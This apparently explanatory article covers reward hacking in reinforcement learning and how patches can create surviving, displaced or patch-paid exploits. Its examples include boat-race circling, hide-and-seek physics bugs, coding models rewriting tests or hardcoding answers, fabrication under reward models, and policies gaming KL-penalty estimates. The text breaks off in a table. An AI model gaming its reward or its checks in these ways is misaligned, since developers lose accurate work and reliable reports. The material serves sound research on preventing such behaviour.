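# When fixes for reward hacking create new exploits in training

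## Rewards, patches and what counts as a new exploit

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Developers who notice a model reward hacking usually change the training by adding a penalty, swapping the grader or repairing the task. This often works, but sometimes the model switches to a different trick, and occasionally the new trick earns a high score only because of the change that stopped the old one.

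### How a score trains a language model

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to turn it into a useful assistant, a stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences and, most recently, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The last two commonly use the same training loop.

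The training loop starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem or a request for advice. The model writes an answer or, in longer tasks, carries out a series of actions such as editing files and running code. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollout, and this score is the only information in the loop about what the designers want. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

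*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training run of 10,400 steps. Each step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million rollouts. Accuracy on a competition maths exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Running so many rollouts also makes loopholes more likely to turn up. A trick that appears by chance in one rollout in 10,000 would appear about 500 times in a run of that size.

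The score usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second neural network trained on comparisons. People, or another AI model, pick the better of two answers, and the network learns to score the preferred one higher. DeepSeek-AI built one for helpfulness from 66,000 such pairs. A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), verifiers give a cleaner signal, but successes may be rare and the signal usually captures only a narrow notion of quality, so the two kinds of reward complement each other.

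Either way, the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true objective, what the designers want. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for maths and coding because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large runs. It used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use risked the same problem. Verifiers are imperfect too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

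How hard a single hack pulls on the policy depends on the optimiser. DeepSeek-AI used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a prominent method for training with verifiers, which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. (The full formula also penalizes the policy for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.) Suppose 4 of 16 answers pass the verifier and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.7, even if one of them cheated. If the problem is too hard to solve honestly and only one answer passes, by cheating, its advantage is about 3.9. Under this formula, training reinforces a hack most strongly on the problems that the policy cannot solve honestly.

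### The boat that would not finish

The standard example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the game, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. The agent caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way round the track and did not finish the course, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

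The circling depended on the course layout as well as the scoring rule. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. A designer could therefore intervene by rewarding each target only once, moving the targets, or adding a reward for progress along the course.

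### Four ways a patch can go wrong

A change to the reward, grader, data or environment is a patch if its purpose is to stop a known reward hack. Many patches succeed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for seeing new screens in Pokémon Red. It stood in the starting town watching animated water and flowers, because every frame counted as new. Its developer raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

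When a patch fails, the old hack may persist in the part that the patch missed, as a surviving exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports an experiment that imitates how societies close legal loopholes. Models trained against simulated rules, and the experimenters added patches as exploits were found. Loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds in five environments. In the environments modelled on pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, the models adapted to the wording of each patch and kept the underlying scheme, because many patches targeted the exploit's visible form rather than its mechanism.

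A patch may also produce a displaced exploit, where it closes one hack completely and the policy switches to another that was already profitable. Dharna and colleagues retell a hide-and-seek experiment in which the hiders at first won every time by grabbing a wall and running away forever across an endless plain. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Training then produced the inventive play they had hoped for, but eventually the seekers found a new hack. They climbed onto boxes and surfed them over the hiders' forts, using a quirk that let agents propel themselves without touching the ground. The quirk had been in the simulator from the start, but it was of little use while the hiders could always outrun everyone.

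Some exploits are rewarded by the patch itself. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes designers who anticipated one. Their policy had learned to pass coding problems by rewriting the tests, and they found a pattern in its internal activity that was strong when it did so. They decided to reduce the advantage of rollouts in which this pattern was strong. A symmetrical penalty would also have raised the advantage of rollouts in which the pattern was unusually weak, rewarding the policy for suppressing the pattern whether or not it stopped cheating. The designers therefore applied the penalty only when the pattern was stronger than average. This removes the bonus for a very weak pattern, but a policy that cheats can still gain by reducing a strong pattern to average.

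Displaced and patch-paid exploits together make up second-order exploits, the new hacks that follow from a patch. The remaining bad outcome is a plain cost, a loss of quality that earns the policy no extra reward. For example, DeepSeek-AI's model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Performance fell slightly, and the company accepted the loss for the sake of readability. Language mixing is more a fault than a hack, but the loss still fits the definition of a plain cost because the policy gained no reward by reasoning a little worse.

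### The removal test

We can tell these outcomes apart by removing the patch, on paper or in a trial run, and checking whether the behaviour would still earn more reward than honest work. If it would, the patch did not create the incentive, and we still need to check whether this is the original hack or a different one. If the behaviour earns more than honest work only while the patch is in place, the patch creates the incentive. A mere drawback of the patch never earns more than honest work, with or without the patch.

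| Outcome | Beats honest work with the patch? | Beats honest work without it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving exploit | Yes | Yes; it is the original hack | Extend the patch to the part it missed |
| Displaced exploit | Yes | Yes; it is a different hack | Keep the patch and close the new hack too |
| Patch-paid exploit | Yes | No | Redesign or withdraw the patch |
| Plain cost | No | No | Weigh the loss against the benefit; soften the patch if the loss is too great |

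Honest work here has to mean the best the policy can currently do. On a problem it cannot solve, an honest attempt earns nothing, so almost any trick earns more. *From Rebound to Remedy* attributes test-rewriting to this situation, in which the policy could not earn enough by solving the problems but could get the same reward by other means.

Whether an exploit counts as new can also depend on how one describes the behaviour. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders exploited a second physics bug by pushing ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the boundary wall and out of the seekers' reach. If the trick is "pushing ramps through the wall", it depends on the wall, which was part of the patch. But if it is "putting ramps out of reach", it would presumably have worked on the open plain too, where hiders could drag a ramp as far as they liked. The broader description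 seems better because putting ramps out of reach is what earned the reward, and it makes this a displaced exploit rather than a new one.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The clearest case of a reward change rewarding unwanted behaviour predates language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. A penalty for falling was enough to teach balancing. Randløv (1998) reported in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned. Reaching a distant goal is harder to learn from a reward given only on arrival, because an agent moving at random rarely gets there. The researchers therefore added a bonus for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding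 away from it. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the bonus on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100 and ends the ride. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction makes a forward step worth 2, while a backward step is still worth −1. One step forward and one back therefore earn 1 in total, and the rider can repeat the pair without limit. Reaching the goal would add 100 only once and end these gains.

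Without the bonus, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of −2, so circling scores worse than riding straight to the goal. By the removal test, the bonus caused the circling. The fix is to subtract as much reward for losing ground as the bonus adds for gaining it, so that a round trip brings no net bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) made this principle general.

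Still, the bicycle bonus was a shaping reward, meaning one added to help the agent learn. It wasn't a patch, because there was no earlier hack for it to stop. The circling therefore doesn't count as an exploit created by a patch, although it shows how an agent can exploit a reward that a patch adds. DeepMind (2020) also describes the target points in the boat race as a shaping reward, although according to OpenAI's own account they were simply the game's score. The difference between exploiting a shaping reward and exploiting a patch is small, however. If someone had patched the boat race with a bonus for progress and no penalty for going backwards, the boat could have kept circling to collect the new bonus.

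### Why the label changes the repair

A developer who mistakes an exploit that was already available for one that the patch itself rewards will withdraw the patch, and the old hack will return. The opposite mistake is to keep a faulty patch and add another to it. In the bicycle example, a penalty for riding in circles would not have fixed the problem, because the agent could collect the same bonus by riding a figure of eight or any other closed route.

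Published accounts often lack the information needed to tell whether a patch caused an exploit or failed to stop it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues classify reward hacks by whether the policy exploits surface features of the text, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment. This classification is useful for other purposes, but it puts a padded answer in the same class in both cases.

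Percentages can also wrongly suggest that a fix has pushed models from one hack to another. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested eight coding models with and without a written rule against cheating in the prompt, with no training involved. With the rule, cases of hardcoding, in which a program contains the expected answers instead of computing them, fell from 50 to 12, and cases of tampering with the test files fell from 35 to 23. Tampering rose from 41% to 66% of all hacks because the rule reduced it less than it reduced hardcoding.

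Even the order of events can be uncertain. In a StarCraft II benchmark, designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy, and the agents learned to let enemy shields regrow so that they could damage them again. In another hack, agents ran out of the area in which the training program controlled them, and the game's competent built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues write that this escape came after a patch for the shield trick, yet the researcher they quote places it in the first experiments, which used no shaping reward. The escape looks like a displaced hack only if it came after the patch; otherwise it was an ordinary hack that no patch caused. The order makes little difference to the repair, because letting a competent player fight the battle would presumably have earned reward with or without the shaping reward, so the escape needed its own fix. The designers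 changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

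## Why changing a reward can move an exploit instead of removing it

Even a careful patch may lead to a new exploit. Almost any reward that differs from the true objective ranks some pair of behaviours in the wrong order, and a patch may only change which pair. How much this matters depends on whether training reaches the behaviours that the reward misranks.

### Rewards that misrank policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) compares a proxy reward with the true reward by how each ranks policies. The two rewards are hackable if some policy A has a higher expected total than some policy B on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward. A tie on either reward doesn't count. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

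The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring only the kitchen can make two unequal outcomes tie but can't reverse their order.

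This holds only while the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else. This policy averages 0.6 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the random policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The same proxy has become hackable because the robot has more policies to choose from.

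Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their result covers any set of policies with room for small variations in every direction, such as the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random). If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, they must rank all its policies in the same order, unless at least one of them gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward increases steadily in one direction across the space of these frequencies. If two rewards increase in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. The result also holds for sets of only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets still leave room for such a change.

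A finite set of policies may not include a change that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. For such sets, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks all policies equally nor copies the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so a proxy can't partly agree with the true ranking.

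In the finite case, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the developer's proxy is one. The impossibility result applies better to language models because they are stochastic policies, although no network can represent every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

### A fine that swaps one exploit for another

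A model that reviews code might earn 1 point for each bug it reports, while the value to the developer is 2 for a real bug and −1 for a false alarm. The model can review carefully, flood the developer with reports, or report only the most obvious bug.

| Review | Real bugs | False alarms | True value | Reward without a fine | With a fine of 4 per false alarm | With a fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
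| Careful | 6 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Flooding | 6 | 14 | −2 | 20 | −36 | −8 |
| Timid | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty for false alarms, flooding the review with them gets the highest reward. A penalty of 4 per false alarm stops the flooding but rewards a timid review more than a careful one. The timid review scored far below the careful one before the penalty was added, so the penalty created this new exploit.

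A fine of 2 puts all three reviews in the right order, as would any fine between about 1.4 and 3.5. But it fails the theorem's stricter requirement because it misranks other possible reviews. For example, a more thorough review with 10 real bugs and 7 false alarms has a true value of 13 but earns only 3, less than the careful review's 4. Only a fine of exactly 1.5 ranks every mix of real bugs and false alarms correctly, because the reward is then always half the true value. A developer would already need to know the true values to calculate this fine.

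### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

The bicycle that circled to collect a one-sided bonus has a more general remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. A move from state *s* to state *s′* then adds this bonus:

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, a trip from A to B to C and back to A adds

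[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so an agent can't gain a net bonus by going around a loop. If γ is below 1, the discounted bonuses over *n* steps add up to γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). The first term approaches zero as *n* grows, so every policy that starts from the same state receives the same total bonus.

Klassen repairs the bicycle bonus this way. Four positions on the way to the goal have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. With the usual penalty of 1 per step, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 4. Together they lose 2, the same as without the bonus. Riding straight from the farthest position earns 106 instead of 97, and every other route from there to the goal gains the same 9. The proof assumes that rewards are discounted or that every ride eventually ends in the same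 final state. If a time limit ends the ride in a different state, the rider keeps whatever potential it has built up, unless the designer resets the potential to zero at the cut-off.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who already know certain things about how their environment behaves. Wiewiora (2011) showed that a learner given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with different estimates of how much each action is worth. The potential therefore influences which actions the learner tries first.

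The same guarantee means that a potential-based bonus cannot correct a wrong reward, because a correction has to change which policy is best. If circling in a lagoon outscores finishing a boat race, circling will still be the best policy after the designer adds a potential-based bonus for progress along the course. But if the designer corrects the score and also wants to help the boat find the finishing line, a potential-based bonus can provide that guidance without adding a new loophole.

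### What the grader leaves out

Economists have faced a similar problem in designing pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the paper's main model, a worker divides attention among several tasks and only the total effort matters to the worker, so higher pay for one task draws attention from the others.

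Their starkest result concerns a builder renovating a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and work done without any care is worthless. Suppose the builder is content to work ten hours a day for a fixed wage. If the homeowner asks for six hours of careful work and four spent on keeping to schedule, the builder has no reason to refuse. The best contract has no bonus, because even a small one for punctuality would make an hour spent on the schedule pay more than an hour of care, and the builder would stop taking care.

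This argument depends on the tasks competing for effort. If teaching basic skills also made it easier to teach creative thinking, pay for test scores could help both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the incentives for competing tasks. By analogy, if a model neglects some quality that is hard to measure, its developer could weaken the reward for whatever crowds that quality out, instead of adding another imperfect measure.

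Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that quality has more dimensions than the grader measures, and that the AI model has a limited amount of effort, such as computation. They also assume that the AI model's behaviour reflects a blend of the grader's weights and the designers' own. They prove that, under these assumptions, the AI model never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension and usually puts in less.

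To see what this implies for a patch, suppose there are three equally important qualities, accuracy, clarity and candour, and that each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. Total quality is then the sum of the three square roots. Suppose also that the grader's weights and the designers' weights count equally in the blend.

| Training signal | Effort on accuracy | Effort on clarity | Effort on candour | Total quality |
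|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |
| Grader measures accuracy only | 67% | 17% | 17% | 1.63 |
| Patch adds clarity at the same weight | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.67 |
| Patch adds clarity at triple weight | 19% | 76% | 5% | 1.53 |

Measuring clarity raises total quality, although the model puts a third less effort into candour. Tripling the weight on clarity makes the model worse than it was before the patch.

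Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. Their proof shows only that training falls short of the ideal whenever the grader leaves something out. A patch can still bring the model closer to the ideal, as the example shows. They expect the shortfall to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds something to check. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

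A controlled experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, shows how closely exploits depend on the reward model. They trained two reward models of matched accuracy on the same pool of preference data, one built on a small Qwen model and the other on a small Llama model. They then trained policies against each and asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Policies trained against the Llama reward model invented details in 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

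The experiment compared graders and did not test a patch, but a developer who had chosen the Llama grader to stop fabrication would have got evasion instead. Policies trained against the Qwen grader left only 10% of the ordinary questions unanswered, which suggests that evasion raised the reward only under the Llama grader. Neither grader reliably penalized answers that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, but neither gave them higher scores, and the frequency of such answers barely changed during training. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that exploits persist when a grader merely fails to catch them and become more common when it rewards them.

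### The nearest unblocked strategy

New exploits often resemble the old ones. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site, explains this with a thought experiment about an AI system that maximises human happiness. The system plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, to a new drug that is not on the list of banned ones, and later to paying people to administer heroin. The argument rests on three premises:

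1. The system searches for whatever scores well on some criterion. If a penalty rules out one option, similar options are likely to score well for the same reason.
2. There are too many similar options for the designers to list. In noughts and crosses they could check every square, but there are always more chemicals and more ways to deliver them.
3. The designers cannot define exactly what they value. Chess also has too many positions to list, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a chess program does not need an endless series of patches to tell winning from losing.

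If all three hold, the best remaining option after a penalty is likely to be a close variant of the penalized exploit that narrowly avoids the penalty. As the system becomes more capable, it can use more of these variants, so the problem returns after each patch.

Reinforcement learning only partly meets the premise about search. It strengthens behaviour the policy already tries, so it tends to find variants close to the policy's current behaviour and may never find distant ones. This makes near misses more likely. For example, models trained on simulated laws kept the same scheme and adapted it to the wording of each patch. Wang, Du and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. When they audited outputs that exceeded a fixed threshold of suspicion, slightly more training outputs than expected collected just below it.

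A patch can prevent more than the specific exploit it targets. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. If its owner forbids breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one, then one of another colour after blue is banned too. But the robot could treat each ban as an example and learn not to break vases at all. A commenter added that neural networks tend to fit simple rules before complicated ones, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another commenter objected that the simplest rule may be the wrong one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the evidence and is simpler than a description of what they want.

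Paul, a commenter on the Arbital article, thought the argument counted mainly against designs that maximise an explicit goal and use improvised penalties to rule out bad solutions. He doubted anyone would build such a system. Developers now add penalties to training rewards, but the resulting model does not necessarily pursue the reward as its own goal.

### When an imperfect patch is good enough

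A patch that leaves exploits open can still work if training does not reach them. GRPO can reinforce only what appears in a rollout, so a run of five million rollouts would probably never reward a trick that the policy tries once in a billion attempts. Training may also miss exploits that take more work than an honest solution, or that require several steps and earn nothing until the last one succeeds. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future definitions should weigh misranked policies by how likely training is to encounter them. That likelihood can change during training, because a policy that learns a new skill also starts to try new things.

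*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that allows for imperfect rewards. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning or, in a traffic simulation, an imitation of human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

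In the traffic simulation, the true objective was to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy was average speed. Under human-like driving, higher average speed was correlated with lower commuting time. But the trained policy parked its cars on the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast and left everyone behind the parked cars waiting. Its true reward was about −57,000, compared with about −2,300 for the reference policy.

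Under this definition, a patch does not have to rank every pair of policies correctly. Suppose the code reviewer's reviews had a true value of 4 before reinforcement learning. The original reward leads to flooding, worth −2, and the fine of 4 leads to the timid review, worth 2. Both values are below 4, so both rewards lead to reward hacking. A fine of 2 leads to the careful review, worth 10, so that patch succeeds even though it still ranks the more thorough review too low. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind in the terms of Skalse and colleagues. Its repaired reward is unhackable on a set of only two policies, the best policy under the repaired reward and the reference policy.

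Laidlaw and colleagues also give a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

The gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and *r* is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy, and it grows fastest when the trained policy adopts behaviour that was rare in the reference policy. If *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.8, and χ² is 1, then the true reward rises by at least 0.25. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the lower bound drops to −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

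The formula also shows how rare an exploit must be for the guarantee to break down. Raising a behaviour from 1% of what the policy does to 50% gives a χ² of about 24, while raising it from 0.01% to 50% gives about 2,500. So a rare exploit is harmless while it stays rare, but if training makes it common, a good correlation at the start guarantees nothing.

The definition can miss exploits because it compares averages. A coding model that improves on most problems and cheats on the rest may still beat its reference policy on average, so a developer would need the removal test to check whether a patch rewards the cheating. Checking a patched reward against the reference policy's outputs can also miss exploits. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so even a large sample of normal driving would not have revealed that the speed reward favoured stopping there.

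## Penalties for drifting from the original model

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, which usually come from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers therefore often penalize the policy, the model being trained, for drifting from that earlier model, known as the reference policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems that train on human preferences still did this in 2026. The penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but does not fix the flaw, and a careless implementation can reward a new exploit.

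### What the penalty charges for

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β is the weight of the penalty and

KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of log(policy probability ÷ reference probability)

over the answers that the policy itself writes. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was, the log ratio is about 2.3, so at a β of 0.1 the answer costs 0.23. An answer that has become rarer has a negative log ratio and earns a small bonus, but the average over all answers is never below zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

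Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which training penalizes the log ratio at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the AI company's guide to its reinforcement learning library TRL, warns that a policy that only maximises a reward model's score may fill its answers with exclamation marks or emojis. It may also write strings that are nothing like natural language but still score highly. The penalty is meant to prevent this, and it is large for such text because the reference policy would almost never write it.

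A hack that the reference policy already uses now and then costs much less. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

This follows because dividing the objective by −β turns it into the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, plus a constant. That divergence is smallest when the two are identical. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out what this means for a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. Two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other, whatever the value of β. Suppose a verifier accepts both correct answers and one kind of hack:

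| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 20% | 38% | 80% |
| Hack | 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong and rejected | 0 | 75% | 52% | about 0% |

Hacks make up a fifth of the accepted answers in every column. A heavier penalty reduces hacks and correct answers by the same proportion. The hack would earn the same reward without the penalty, so it counts as a surviving exploit under the removal test.

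Actual training can depart from this solution because all prompts share the same weights. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each. These wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers at the start. The share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, because training on the other 63 problems discouraged that answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs.

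### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can follow a flawed reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing.

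The large model's score fitted a simple formula:

gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* log *d*), where *d* = √KL

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. Whatever their values, the formula implies that the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

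Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting point, policies trained with it scored higher on the small reward model but not measurably higher on the large one. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar outcome with newer models. Policies trained against an AI judge hacked it to a similar extent at penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, according to a stronger judge.

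Stopping early can still be very useful to a developer who doesn't know when quality will start to fall. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts. Another AI model then compared its summaries with human ones. The trained model won 7.2% of the comparisons without a KL penalty and 40.2% with one.

Even so, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge". The policy still maximises the same flawed reward, only within a smaller range. Keeping models close to their originals also had only a weak effect in the simulated legal systems described earlier. Several large training runs with verifiers have dropped the penalty because a policy may have to move far from its starting point to reason better.

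### When the penalty pays the policy

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from the log ratios of the tokens that the policy samples, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible answer. This estimate is right on average only if the program samples from the policy's full distribution. Hugging Face warns that some common sampling settings break this condition and can push the estimate below zero. The total reward is the score minus β times the estimate, so a negative estimate increases the reward. The company adds that exploiting this may be much easier than learning the task.

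One such setting is a minimum length. Suppose the program blocks the token that ends an answer until the policy has written 20 other tokens. At each of these 20 positions, the reference policy gives the end token a probability of 1%. The policy raises this to 99% and shrinks every other token in proportion. Since the program can't choose the end token, it samples from the remaining 1%. Each token it picks is then 99 times less likely under the policy than under the reference policy:

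log(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ −4.6

The log ratios of twenty such tokens add up to about −92, so at a β of 0.1 the policy receives a bonus of 9.2. The true KL divergence at each position is about 4.5, because with unrestricted sampling the policy would nearly always produce the end token, which has a log ratio of +4.6. A correct penalty would therefore have reduced the reward by about 9 over the 20 positions.

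The tokens that remain available keep their relative probabilities, so those 20 tokens look just like the reference policy's writing, and a developer reading the rollouts would see nothing wrong. But if the developer later removed the minimum length, the model would end its answer immediately 99% of the time.

Two versions of Hugging Face's guide contradict each other on this case. In the FAQ, the policy can give "a very low log prob to the EOS token" (the end token) and very high probabilities to the others. In the version quoted by a user in *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a thread on the company's forum, it can give "a very high log prob to the EOS token" and very low probabilities to the others. The arithmetic supports the forum version. The estimate turns negative when the policy gives the sampled tokens less probability than the reference policy does, as the FAQ also states.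 Lowering the end token's probability from 1% to almost nothing would make the other tokens slightly more likely and penalize the policy by about 0.01 per token.

Top-k sampling, in which the program picks only from the *k* likeliest tokens, allows a similar trick. If the reference policy gives the 50 likeliest tokens 95% of the probability and the policy scales their probabilities down to a total of 50%, the program still picks from the same 50, but each pick has a log ratio of about −0.64. According to the forum version, a policy can also exploit the padding tokens that fill out shorter answers in a batch, unless the program leaves them out of the calculation.

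In all of these exploits, the policy gains reward from the KL penalty, which was added to prevent reward hacking. Without the penalty, it would gain nothing by moving probability to a blocked token. To prevent this, Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length. A program could also apply the same block to both models before comparing them. In the example above, both models would then give each sampled token the same probability, and the bonus would disappear. Hugging Face does not report how often policies have learned such tricks in practice.

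### Choosing an estimator

There is more than one way to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Let *r* be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's own. The two common estimators are

k1 = −log *r*

k3 = *r* − 1 − log *r*

The k1 estimator is the plain log ratio. The k3 estimator adds *r* − 1 to it, where *r* is the original model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. This term averages zero over the policy's own samples, so both estimators have the same average. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative. In the minimum-length example, it would have given a penalty of about 93 per token instead of a reward of 4.6.

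A developer can subtract either estimate from the reward, where the optimiser treats it as part of the score. The alternative is to add it to the loss, a quantity that the optimiser lowers directly by working out how each weight affects it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition maths:

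| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable | Unstable at some penalty weights |
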